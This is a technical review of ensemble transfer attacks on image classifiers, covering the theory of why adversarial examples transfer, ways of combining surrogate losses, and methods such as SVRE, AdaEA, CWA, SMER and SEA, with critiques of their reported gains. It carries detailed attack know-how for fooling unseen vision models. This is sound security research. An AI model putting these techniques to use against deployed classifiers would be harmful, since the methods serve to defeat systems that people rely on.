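The equation is correct for any set of numbers, but the advice doesn't follow from it. The variance is measured over the outputs of the whole population of networks, which the attacker doesn't choose. Higher variance also doesn't necessarily mean that the example fools more networks. Suppose the correct label is $+1$ and each network answers with the sign of its output. If every network outputs $-1$, the average loss is 4 and the example fools them all. If half output $-3$ and half output $+1$, the example fools only half of the networks, but the average loss doubles to 8 because the vulnerability is still 4 and the variance adds another 4.

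In the paper's experiments, the variance hardly mattered. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three collections (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10), then used ensembles of up to 18 networks to attack a ResNet-18. The attacks succeeded more often as they added networks. But the variance was only about a tenth of the loss in the tests that tracked the attack step by step, and about a hundredth of the vulnerability when they enlarged the ensembles on CIFAR-10. These results support using more surrogates, but they don't show that disagreement among networks over the finished example helps it transfer.

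### Flatness

The loss on the surrogates may have several equally low minima, some narrow and others flat, and the examples found at them may not transfer equally well. If a new network's loss surface looks like the surrogates' but is slightly shifted, an example from a narrow minimum may have a high loss on the new network, while one from a flat minimum still has a low loss. This matches the maps from 2016, on which an image near the middle of the surrogates' shared region had the best chance of fooling another network.

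Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, put the idea into a bound. They define the loss so that low values mean a successful attack:

$$R_{\text{victims}}(\hat x) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{surrogates}}(\hat x) + \text{sharpness} + \frac{1}{c_1}\mathcal{D} + c_2 r + \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the example's average loss over the population of possible victims, and the first term on the right is its average loss on the attacker's surrogates. Sharpness is the surrogates' highest average loss within a distance $\rho$ of the example, minus their average loss at the example, so it is small at a flat minimum. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how differently the surrogate and victim populations respond to examples whose loss on the surrogate population is at most $r$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ trade one term off against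 another, and the last term, $\varepsilon$, allows for the limited number of surrogates.

If two examples do equally well on the surrogates, the bound is better for the one in the flatter region, but $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the difference. With 64 surrogates, 150,528 input values and $\rho$ equal to the budget, $\varepsilon$ is about 20, while the loss lies between 0 and 1. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 would take about 26,000 surrogates. A larger $\rho$ also reduces $\varepsilon$, but the sharpness term then covers a wider region and cannot decrease.

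Zheng and colleagues based an attack on this reasoning and report that it outperformed 23 others. Their result is evidence for combining flatness with a varied set of surrogates, but not for the bound, because the attack didn't use the bound's numerical value. Zheng and colleagues consider flatness insufficient without well-chosen surrogates, and Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

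### Why networks would share a weakness

The first two results measure how far the attacker's example falls short of the best possible one, but they don't imply that the best possible one works well. Ensemble attacks work only if the networks in the population share a weakness. If the networks had nothing in common, an attacker with unlimited surrogates would find the best common perturbation, but it would fool hardly any of them.

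*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label well, but people cannot make sense of them and a small change to the picture can disrupt them. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including these. Two networks trained on similar pictures would then pick up many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that alters those patterns would mislead both. In the simple model of common and private gradients, the shared patterns would supply the common part.

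Ilyas and colleagues found that the features networks pick up from adversarial examples also help to label new, ordinary pictures, which a quirk of one training set would not do. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that overfitting alone can't explain why networks are sensitive to adversarial changes, and that examples transfer between different architectures and training sets because these features are useful.

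The digit tests of 2013 fit this account less well. Few examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the same collection, even though both halves should contain the same predictive patterns. At least in those tiny networks, much of the vulnerability seems to have come from the particular training pictures or from chance in training.

The claim that people can't make sense of the features is also doubtful for large ensembles. *Scaling Laws* found that perturbations looked more like the target as they were built on more surrogates. With all 64 networks and a budget of 64/255, four times the common one, fur appeared for cats, antlers for deer and tyres for cars. According to the paper, this suggests that a large ensemble picks out features that networks have in common. If so, the part of a perturbation that all networks share may be closer to what people see than the part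 that fools one network. However, the evidence comes from looking at pictures, and such a large budget allows changes that a smaller one would rule out.

A newer explanation places the weakness in the network instead of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so a small change aimed at one can disturb another. On this view, an example would transfer to the extent that features overlap in similar ways in different networks. Training on similar data might cause similar overlaps, so both explanations could be partly right.

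### Victims from another population

The *Scaling Laws* theorem assumes that the victim comes from the same population as the surrogates, which the attacker has no reason to believe in the zero-knowledge setting. Yao and colleagues offer an extension for victims that differ from the surrogates, but it treats both as draws from one larger distribution, such as that of all networks with low error. Attackers use whatever models are public rather than sampling from that distribution.

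Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer can share a training set and still differ so much in architecture and training that the usual assumption fails. Their term $\mathcal{D}$ accounts for this difference. In its simplest version, $\mathcal{D}$ is the largest gap between the two populations' average losses over all examples that work well on the surrogate population. This makes the bound on the effect of switching populations nearly a tautology, since the victims' average loss is at most the surrogates' average loss plus the largest possible difference between them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute $\mathcal{D}$ without access to the victims, and they use it only as a guide to choosing surrogates.

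They cite earlier findings that convolutional and transformer-like networks have different weaknesses, and that adversarial training changes a network's weaknesses. So their surrogates include ordinary and adversarially trained versions of both families. This is a sensible way to cover more kinds of network, but it can only account for differences that someone has already noticed.

Even if $\mathcal{D}$ were small and known, these results would not guarantee that an example fools a particular victim, because they all concern averages over a population. An attacker usually faces one victim, and an example that fools nine networks in ten may still fail against it. The victim's developer may also have deliberately made the network resistant to such examples. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training a network to ignore brittle features would do this by removing the weakness that it shares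 with the surrogates.

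## How should the losses of several networks be combined?

Most of the theory assumes that the attacker averages the surrogates' losses, but the attacker can instead average their logits or probabilities. Each network computes logits, softmax turns them into probabilities, and the attacker computes a loss from those. The stage at which the attacker averages changes which surrogates have the most influence on the image.

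### Probabilities, logits or losses

Liu and colleagues averaged probabilities in 2016, and Dong and colleagues added the other two versions a year later. Write $l_k(x)$ for the logits of surrogate $k$, $p_k$ for its probabilities and $w_k$ for its weight. The weights add up to one and are usually $1/K$ for $K$ surrogates. The three losses for a label $y$ are

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x),$$

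$$J_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\Big)_y,$$

$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y \mid x).$$

Averaging the networks' logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to one.

Suppose a targeted attack uses two surrogates that choose between two labels. One gives the target label a probability of 0.90, and the other gives it 0.01. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.455, for a loss of 0.79. Averaging the logits gives the target label a probability of 0.23, for a loss of 1.46. Averaging the separate losses, 0.11 and 4.61, gives 2.36.

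The attack follows the slope of the loss, so its response to each network matters more than its size. Let $z_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$ be the log-odds of the target on network $k$, and call the rate at which the combined loss falls as $z_k$ rises the "pull" on that network. For averaged probabilities, logits and losses, respectively, the pull is

$$\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \frac{1-P}{K}, \qquad \frac{1-p_k}{K},$$

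where $P$ is the probability computed from the averaged logits.

| What the attacker averages | Loss | Pull on the fooled network (0.90) | Pull on the resistant network (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.79 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| Logits | 1.46 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Losses | 2.36 | 0.05 | 0.495 |

Averaging probabilities gives the network that the example already fools nine times as much weight as the resistant one. Averaging losses gives the resistant network ten times as much weight as the fooled one, and averaging logits weights both equally. Only the ratios matter for attacks that take the sign of the gradient, because they discard its overall size. The attack multiplies each weight by the gradient of $z_k$ with respect to the pixels, so a network that responds sharply to small changes has more influence than the table suggests.

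In an untargeted attack, averaging losses has the opposite effect. Suppose the two networks assign probabilities of 0.10 and 0.99 to the correct label, so the example again fools only the first. With averaged losses, the pull away from the correct label is 0.45 on the fooled network and 0.005 on the resistant one. With averaged probabilities, the pulls are 0.083 and 0.009, and with averaged logits, both are 0.116. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the average loss by making a fooled network more confident in its mistake.

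This fits the results of Dong and colleagues, who compared the three versions in untargeted attacks. They used Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and a 152-layer ResNet, held out each in turn, and attacked the other three with a budget of 16/255. These are the success rates on the held-out network (in per cent), averaged over the four:

| Attack | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses |
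|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.1 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| I-FGSM | 57.8 | 50.8 | 49.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 78.8 | 75.4 | 72.6 |

Averaging the logits worked best on every held-out network with every attack tested. But three of the four networks are closely related, and the comparison doesn't include targeted attacks, where averaging the losses gives the most weight to the network that is hardest to fool.

There may be a further reason why averaged logits work well in untargeted attacks. The definitions give

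$$J_{\text{logit}} = J_{\text{loss}} + \log \sum_c \prod_k p_k(c \mid x)^{w_k},$$

where $c$ runs over all the labels. The sum equals 1 if the networks all give the same probabilities and is smaller if they disagree. If two examples cause the same average loss, $J_{\text{logit}}$ is therefore higher for the one on which the surrogates agree more closely about the wrong answer. It's plausible that such an example would transfer better, but this comparison doesn't test it. Dong and colleagues' own explanation is that logits preserve finer detail about each network's output.

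*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) ranks the three versions in the same order, but ranks a fourth method above them all. This method attacks only one surrogate at each step and switches between them. The ranking relies on gradient formulas that don't match direct differentiation. For averaged logits, the formula contains the networks' average probability (0.455 in the targeted example) instead of the probability computed from the averaged logits (0.23). The ranking is also justified by the size of the gradient, which has no effect on a sign step. A safer argument for attacking one surrogate at a time is that it takes less computation, which is the advantage given in *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks.

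If the attacker raises the target class's logit directly, as Zhao and colleagues do, averaging the networks' logits is the same as averaging their losses. The loss then pushes equally on each network's target logit, however successful the attack already is.

### Gradient conflict

In every version, each step follows a weighted sum of the surrogates' gradients. If the gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel, which researchers call gradient conflict.

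Suppose that $K$ gradients all have length 1 and that the cosine between any two of them is $c$. The length of their average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}},$$

and the cosine between the average and each gradient has the same value. For perpendicular gradients, $c$ is zero and the value is the familiar $1/\sqrt{K}$, which falls from 0.5 for four surrogates to 0.125 for 64. A sign step makes up for the shorter average, since every pixel moves by the full step size anyway, but it can't make up for the poor alignment.

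The 2016 experiment found that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular on ImageNet. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also reports very low cosines between the signs of different networks' gradients, but shows them for only one image. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with similar architectures have more similar gradients. Gradients therefore probably conflict most in ensembles of networks with different architectures, which attackers want when the target network is unknown.

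According to *Scaling Laws*, conflict can stop the optimization in a large ensemble. Liu and colleagues ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 networks and found that the ensemble's gradient at the resulting images shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. They suggest that ordinary networks' gradients cancel because their directions are random.

Random directions can't be the full explanation, because the average of 30 perpendicular gradients still has length 0.18. The gradients cancel completely only if they oppose each other slightly on average. For 30 networks, the formula above gives an average cosine of $-0.034$.

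Gradients also cancel completely at an optimum of the average loss, where no small change can improve the average, even if one could still improve the result on any one network. A vanishing gradient might therefore mean that the attack has stalled too early, or that it has found the best nearby image for the surrogates as a group. Despite cancellation, MI-FGSM's success rate still rose with the number of surrogates in *Scaling Laws*, although it was less successful than attacks designed to reduce conflict.

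### Variance reduction

Xiong and colleagues argue that with a plain average, adversarial examples overfit to the ensemble because the surrogates' gradients vary so much. Their attack, SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), adapts a method from network training that reduces the variance of gradients computed on random samples of data. SVRE uses the surrogates in place of the data.

Each step starts by computing the gradient of the whole ensemble, $g^{ens}$, at the current image $x_t$. The attack then makes a copy of the image, $\tilde x_0 = x_t$, and moves the copy $M$ times. For each move, it picks a surrogate $k$ at random and computes a corrected gradient:

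$$\tilde g_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m, y) - \big(\nabla_x J_k(x_t, y) - g^{ens}\big).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the ensemble's at the starting image. The attack adds each corrected gradient to an inner running total, as in MI-FGSM, and moves the copy according to the signs of that total. After $M$ moves, it discards the copy, adds the inner total to an outer one and moves the real image once.

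Suppose that for one pixel at $x_t$, surrogate A's gradient is $+5$ and surrogate B's is $-3$, so the ensemble's gradient is their average, $+1$. After a few moves, the surrogates' gradients are $+4.5$ and $-2.8$. Without correction, they would push the pixel in opposite directions, depending on which surrogate the attack picked. The corrected values are $4.5 - (5 - 1) = 0.5$ for A and $-2.8 - (-3 - 1) = 1.2$ for B, so both push it the same way. Their average, 0.85, is also the average of the uncorrected gradients, so the correction reduces the scatter without changing the average direction. The average is preserved exactly only if the attacker averages losses. It is preserved approximately with averaged logits, which Xiong and colleagues used for their baseline, because the ensemble's gradient then isn't the average of the individual gradients.

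Xiong and colleagues tested SVRE on four convolutional networks, holding out each in turn. SVRE raised the average success rate from the plain ensemble's 62.8% to 79.0% with I-FGSM, and from 84.1% to 93.6% with MI-FGSM. The gain fell to 1.3 percentage points when the basic attack also shifted, resized and rescaled the image, because that attack already succeeded 97.1% of the time without SVRE.

SVRE also needs much more computation. With four surrogates and 16 inner moves, each step takes 36 gradient computations instead of four. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Xiong and colleagues ran the plain ensemble for more steps. Its success on the victims fell, so more steps alone don't help. But an attacker could use the same computation for random transformations of the image. SVRE's gain over the attack that already uses them is small, which suggests that they would achieve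 much of the same effect.

Xiong and colleagues used 16 inner moves, about the number at which success peaked in a test on three adversarially trained networks that were also victims in the main experiments. If they chose 16 because of that test, they used information that an attacker in the zero-knowledge setting wouldn't have. Their reported gain on those networks, about 10 points with MI-FGSM, could then be somewhat too high.

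### Adaptive weights

Equal weights are only a default. Dong and colleagues' winning untargeted entry in the 2017 competition gave seven of its eight networks equal weights and the other a quarter as much. Chen and colleagues' adaptive ensemble attack (AdaEA) recalculates the weights at every step, using only the surrogates.

For each surrogate $i$, the attack takes a trial step along the signs of that network's gradient. It then runs the resulting image through every surrogate $k$ and records the loss, $s_{k,i}$. The score of surrogate $i$ is

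$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq i} \frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}},$$

and a softmax over the scores gives the weights. Each ratio compares the loss that network $i$'s step causes on network $k$ with the loss that $k$'s own step causes there. A ratio near 1 means that the borrowed step works almost as well.

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights respond to differences in the ratios. Chen and colleagues set it to 10. With this value, four surrogates with average ratios of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

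The method gives more weight to surrogates whose steps also work on the others, which makes sense if the victim resembles the ensemble as a whole. But a lone transformer among convolutional networks would probably get a low weight, since its steps would transfer poorly to the rest. If the victim were also a transformer, the surrogate with the low weight would be the most useful one. This is less of a problem in Chen and colleagues' tests, because their main ensemble has two networks from each family.

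AdaEA also filters out pixels where the surrogates' gradients conflict. At each pixel, a network's gradient is a vector of three numbers, one for each color channel. The attack averages the cosines between the surrogates' vectors and sets the combined gradient to zero wherever the average is $-0.3$ or lower. With I-FGSM, the pixel's value then doesn't change in that step.

The average cosine between four vectors can't be lower than $-1/3$, so with this threshold the filter acts only where the four directions cancel almost completely. If the directions at each pixel were random, it would remove about 3.5% of the pixels. It therefore does little about ordinary disagreement, such as nearly perpendicular gradients.

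Chen and colleagues tested the attack with two convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, on eight victims, four of each type. They used I-FGSM with a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, they report an average improvement of more than 15% over SVRE, which improved on the plain ensemble by only about 3%.

### Flat regions and aligned gradients

In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) doubt that reducing variance is the right aim. They cite earlier work in which the variance of the gradients didn't always track generalization. In their common weakness attack (CWA), a lower loss $L$ means greater success.

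Near its own local optimum $p_i$, the loss of network $i$ is approximately

$$L_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of that network's loss at $p_i$. If an image is far from a network's optimum and the loss curves steeply there, the example works badly on that network. Assuming that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated, Chen and colleagues bound the average of the second term by the average sharpness times the average squared distance. They then try to reduce each factor separately.

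To find flatter regions, the attack first makes the example slightly worse and then improves it from there:

$$x_t^r = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t + r \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big\}, \qquad x_t^f = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t^r - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t^r))\big\}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss of the whole ensemble, and the attack uses the total movement, $x_t^f - x_t$, as its update. It thus follows the gradient at a nearby image with a higher loss, which steers it towards flat minima. Zheng and colleagues' later bound also supports seeking such minima.

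To bring the image closer to all the networks' optima, the attack visits the surrogates one after another, taking a small step on each:

$$x_t^i = \mathrm{Clip}\big\{x_t^{i-1} - \beta\, \nabla_x L_i(x_t^{i-1})\big\}, \qquad x_t^0 = x_t.$$

After the last surrogate, $n$, the method moves the image $x_t$ in the direction of the total displacement, $x_t^n - x_t$, with a larger step size. When Chen and colleagues combine this with the search for flat regions, they normalize the gradients first because their sizes differ so much.

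It may not be obvious why taking turns should align the gradients. Suppose there are two surrogates with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the current image. The attack computes the second network's gradient only after moving by $-\beta g_1$, so it gets roughly $g_2 - \beta H_2 g_1$ instead of $g_2$. Averaged over both possible orders, the total movement is

$$-\beta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla_x (g_1 \cdot g_2).$$

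The first part is an ordinary ensemble step. The second moves the image towards places where the dot product of the two networks' gradients is larger, so a step that helps against one network also helps against the other. This second part is much smaller when $\beta$ is small, but it needs no extra computation.

Chen and colleagues justify seeking alignment with an inequality,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x - p_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; -\frac{2C}{n} \sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j,$$

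where $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the curvature. It can't hold everywhere. If the gradients are aligned, the right-hand side is negative, but a squared distance never is. The inequality makes sense where the gradients add up to zero, as they do at an optimum of the average loss inside the perturbation budget. There, the right-hand side equals $C$ times the average squared length of the gradients, so small gradients mean that the image is close to every network's own optimum. Earlier in the attack, seeking alignment is a reasonable heuristic that the inequality doesn't support.

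Chen and colleagues tested CWA on 31 victims, including convolutional networks, transformers and defended networks. They report that CWA with momentum achieved a 30% improvement over MI-FGSM with averaged logits on the strongest defended networks. *Scaling Laws* mostly uses a version of CWA that also alters the image's frequency spectrum before each gradient computation. For the target "car", this addition raised the success rate from 44% to 65% on a Swin transformer and from 52% to 58% on a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

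### One surrogate at a time

In *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, Tang, Wang and colleagues argue against suppressing disagreement among the surrogates. They say SVRE and AdaEA work well when the surrogates and the victim come from the same family but lose much of their advantage otherwise, because they remove what is distinctive about each surrogate. Their attack, SMER, keeps SVRE's inner and outer loops but drops the correction.

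In the inner loop, the attack goes through the surrogates in random order and uses each once before starting again. At every move, it takes the gradient of a single surrogate, $f_k$, and adds it to a running total:

$$\tilde g \leftarrow \tilde\mu\, \tilde g + \frac{\nabla_x J(\omega_k f_k(\tilde x), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\omega_k f_k(\tilde x), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad \tilde x \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}\big\{\tilde x + \beta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g)\big\}.$$

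Here $\omega_k$ is the surrogate's weight, which multiplies its logits. Dividing by the sum of absolute values gives each surrogate's gradient the same size before it is added to the total. When the inner loop ends, the attack adds that loop's normalized total to the outer total and updates the real image once.

The attack also adjusts the weights at each inner move. It computes $R$, the loss of the weighted ensemble on the current image, and takes a gradient step on the weights to reduce $-\ln R$. Tang and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning with $R$ as the reward. It is also gradient ascent, since $R$ is a differentiable function of the weights.

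The learned weights may not help much, for two reasons. First, they can raise $R$ simply by favoring networks that the example already fools, which increases the ensemble's loss without improving the image. Second, they have little influence on the image, because the attack normalizes each gradient after applying them. If there were two labels, any positive weight would produce the same step. With 1,000 labels, the weight changes how much each wrong label contributes to the gradient, but not how much the surrogate contributes overall. The gains therefore seem more likely to come from attacking one surrogate at a time.

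If that is right, SMER may be closer to CWA than its rationale suggests. The calculation for two surrogates showed that taking turns on different networks tends to align their gradients, whether or not the designer intended it. The calculation applies only approximately to SMER, because it assumes small steps along the raw gradients, while SMER's inner steps use signs and momentum.

### Comparing the reported gains

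Tang and colleagues compared SMER with the plain ensemble, SVRE and AdaEA on defended victims. The surrogates were four ordinary convolutional networks. With MI-FGSM as the basic attack, they report these average success rates (in per cent):

| Victims | Plain ensemble | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 44.0 | 54.2 | 37.0 | 62.1 |
| Networks that alter the input first | 55.6 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.6 |
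| Robust vision transformers | 52.9 | 60.4 | 52.0 | 64.6 |

SMER does best in every row, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because Tang and colleagues probably copied some of the other results from Xiong and colleagues instead of running those attacks again. For the adversarially trained networks and those that alter the input, the individual results for the plain ensemble and SVRE match the earlier published ones to within rounding.

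This could explain an odd pattern in the AdaEA results. AdaEA does worse than the plain ensemble on all three adversarially trained networks. But on a defense that reduces the number of color levels in the image, its success rate is 69.8%, compared with 39.7% for the plain ensemble and 43.4% for SVRE. A small difference in how the two teams implemented that defense could produce such a gap. If so, part of SMER's lead on that defense, where its success rate is 83.2%, would come from the implementation rather than the attack.

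AdaEA's lead over SVRE may also depend on SVRE's settings. Xiong and colleagues gave SVRE four inner moves per surrogate, or 16 for four surrogates. Chen, Yin and colleagues write that they set the number to 4, "following its default setting". If they meant four moves in total, their version of SVRE had a quarter of the usual number. This may partly explain why SVRE gained about 3% in their CIFAR tests but 16 points with the same basic attack in the original paper, although the images, surrogates and budget also differed.

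All these gains are claims from the papers that introduced the methods. Wang and colleagues later tested many kinds of transfer attack under the same settings and found that some methods fail to beat established baselines. They suspect that some earlier comparisons were unfair.

Papers often compare methods using the same number of steps, but the computation per step can differ widely. For four surrogates, the plain ensemble computes four gradients per step, and SVRE computes 36. AdaEA computes only four, but it also runs four trial images through every network. The alignment part of CWA computes one gradient per surrogate, but each depends on the previous result, so the attacker can't compute them in parallel.

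## How many surrogates are needed, and how varied must they be?

Most ensemble attacks use fewer than five surrogates, and methods such as SVRE and SMER are designed to use them more effectively. An attacker can also add more networks, since many pretrained classifiers are free to download. But each network takes time and memory, so it matters how quickly the gains from extra networks shrink and whether a fifth network should resemble the first four.

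### From one surrogate to 64

To measure the gains, Liu and colleagues drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 networks from the public classifiers in *Scaling Laws*, doubling the size each time. They used each ensemble to alter 100 photographs so that they would be classified in turn as a cat, a car, a ship, a deer and a bird. They ran CWA for 40 steps, also changing the image's frequency spectrum, and limited the perturbation to 8/255, half the usual limit. The seven victim networks were Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts.

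They summarize the logarithmic growth in success as a straight line in $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of surrogates:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C.$$

Since $\log 1 = 0$, $C$ is the predicted success rate with a single surrogate. If the logarithm has base 2, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds $\alpha$ percentage points. For example, if $C$ is 5% and $\alpha$ is 10 points, the predicted rate is 25% with four surrogates, 45% with 16 and 65% with 64. Rising from 5% to 25% therefore takes three extra networks, while rising from 45% to 65% takes 48.

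In this example, the line reaches 100% at about 724 networks, after which the formula predicts success rates above 100%. In practice the curve has to flatten earlier, and Liu and colleagues say their formula holds only while success is well below the ceiling.

Liu and colleagues report that, for a given target label, victims with the same architecture have the same $\alpha$, whatever their other settings. $C$ varies with the victim, the target label and the settings of the attack. Each doubling of the number of surrogates would thus raise the attack's success rate by the same amount on two Swin transformers of different sizes, but from different starting rates. That's a strong claim to base on seven victims from three families, and they fitted lines to only four of those victims.

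The paper also describes the victims' loss as falling exponentially with the number of surrogates, which doesn't fit its own observations. It reports that the loss mirrors the success rate, so the loss must fall by a roughly fixed amount each time the number of surrogates doubles. An exponential fall would be far faster, because each added network would remove a fixed proportion of the loss.

With few surrogates, the results varied a lot depending on which networks were in the ensemble. One possible reason is that only 11 of the 64 surrogates use attention between image patches, while the rest are convolutional. A random ensemble of four has a 46% chance of containing none of the 11, compared with 3% for an ensemble of 16. Including at least one could make a large difference against a Swin transformer. The scaling curve therefore mixes two effects, because a larger random ensemble usually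 contains more kinds of network as well as more networks.

With only 100 images, sampling error adds to the spread, so the change from one ensemble size to the next is weak evidence. The trend over six doublings is much more reliable.

### Gains from four to 20

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* shows how much extra networks can raise the success rate of untargeted attacks. Its 20 surrogates are all convolutional and include ResNets, VGGs, DenseNets and DPNs (dual path networks). The attack was MI-FGSM with averaged logits, ten steps and a budget of 16/255, on 1,000 images. The table gives success rates in per cent. Its last column shows the paper's own method, the Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA), which draws a new set of four networks from the 20 at each step.

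| Victim | The same four throughout | All 20 at every step | Four drawn at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 89.7 | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| ResNet with 152 layers | 91.2 | 98.9 | 97.4 |
| ViT-B | 54.7 | 85.5 | 77.3 |
| Swin-B | 52.0 | 87.4 | 78.6 |
| Four defended networks (average) | 73.4 | 93.6 | 89.0 |

Going from four surrogates to 20 is about 2.3 doublings. On average, each doubling raised the success rate by 3 to 4 points on the two ordinary convolutional victims, where it was already close to 100%, and by 13 to 15 points on the two transformers. Four surrogates achieve most of the success that 20 do against a convolutional victim, but attacks trained on even 20 convolutional surrogates fail against ViT-B about one time in seven.

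Extra networks also help less when the basic attack is stronger. Going from four networks to 20 raised MI-FGSM's average success rate over all eight victims from 72.6% to 93.2%. For an attack that also searches for flat regions of the loss, the average rose only from 92.9% to 97.6%.

### Drawing a few surrogates at each step

Success grows with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, but computation grows in proportion to the number. A ten-step attack on four networks needs 40 gradient computations per image, and a forty-step attack on 64 networks needs 2,560. The frequency changes in *Scaling Laws* multiply that figure, because the attack computes a gradient for several altered copies of the image.

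SEA keeps the cost per step fixed. At each step it picks $m$ networks at random from a pool of $s$, averages their logits and follows the gradient as usual. Over $N$ steps, the expected number of different networks that it uses is

$$s\left(1 - \left(\frac{s-m}{s}\right)^{N}\right).$$

For ten steps with four networks from a pool of 20, that comes to about 18. In the table above, this attack gets most of the benefit of all 20 networks with about a fifth of the gradient computations.

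The paper explains the gain by distinguishing variety within a step from variety across steps, and measures both by the cosines between gradients. These cosines hardly change, so they are poor support for the explanation. When a fourth network joined a pool of three and the attack still used three at a time, success on four defended victims rose from 30.8% to 35.1%, but the cosine between successive steps' gradients only fell from 0.0023 to 0.0022.

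Momentum probably accounts for much of the effect. The decay factor was 1 in these tests, so the running total gives every past step's gradient the same weight. By the last step, it combines the gradients of nearly all the networks in the pool, even though the attack never computed more than four at once.

The trade-off is easiest to see with a pool of four. These results use MI-FGSM and are averaged over eight victims. The times are for 1,000 images.

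| Networks used | Success rate (%) | Time (minutes) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at every step | 45.2 | 5.4 | 18.4 |
| Three of the four, drawn at each step | 45.2 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| Two of the four, drawn at each step | 44.4 | 3.1 | 11.2 |
| The same three throughout | 40.6 | 4.5 | 13.3 |

Drawing three networks at a time thus matches using all four, while a fixed three scores almost 5 points lower. But the 18.4 GB figure looks too high. Two attacks that only resize the image or smooth its gradient, and so need about the same computation, use 14.3 GB with all four networks and 13.2 or 13.3 GB with three. The real memory saving is probably closer to 1 GB than 5 GB.

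Using three surrogates at a time doesn't always work as well as using all four. When the attack also resized the image at random, three at a time had a success rate of 62.9%, compared with 64.8% for all four and 58.4% for a fixed three. Using two at a time was faster, but its success rate of 58.7% was only slightly better than that of the fixed three.

SEA needs extra memory or time that these figures may not fully reflect. Keeping 20 networks in memory takes almost 5 GB. Loading them as needed avoids this but adds a little over two minutes to a run, by the paper's estimate for four networks at each of ten steps. Even so, with MI-FGSM, using two networks at a time from the pool of 20 reached 82.4% in 5.3 minutes, including loading, compared with 72.7% in 5.4 minutes for a fixed set of four.

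The gains slowed once the pool grew beyond 20 networks. The paper enlarged it to 40, still drawing four at each step, and attributed the slowdown to saturation. But a ten-step attack uses only about 26 of the 40 networks on average, so doubling the pool from 20 increases the number used by less than 50%. An attack with more steps might have gained more from the larger pool.

Another test supports this reading. An attack that makes ten independent draws of two networks from a pool of 20 uses 13 different networks on average. Preventing repeats made the attack use all 20 and raised its success rate from 83.5% to 85.5% with the same amount of computation. A more elaborate rule, which learned how often to pick each network, reached only 83.0%.

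Using more networks also worked better than combining a few in more sophisticated ways. SEA, which draws four networks from 20 at each step and averages their logits, fooled the eight victims 88.4% of the time. With four fixed networks, SMER reached 80.4%, SVRE 79.8%, AdaEA 73.8% and CWA 73.2%. All of them took longer than SEA, which ran in six minutes compared with 93 for SMER. SEA had access to five times as many networks in this comparison, but so would an attacker who can download them.

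### Mixing convolutional networks and transformers

Ensembles that mix two kinds of network are especially prone to gradient conflict. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack for them called NAMEA, which makes use of the fact that the two kinds rely on different parts of a picture.

Zou and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap tool, to find the areas of 1,000 photographs that mattered most to ResNet-18. Grad-CAM weights each of a layer's feature maps by how strongly the correct label's logit responds to it, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive values. When the researchers covered those areas with noise, accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. They infer that the areas a convolutional network neglects are likely to matter to a transformer,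 and vice versa.

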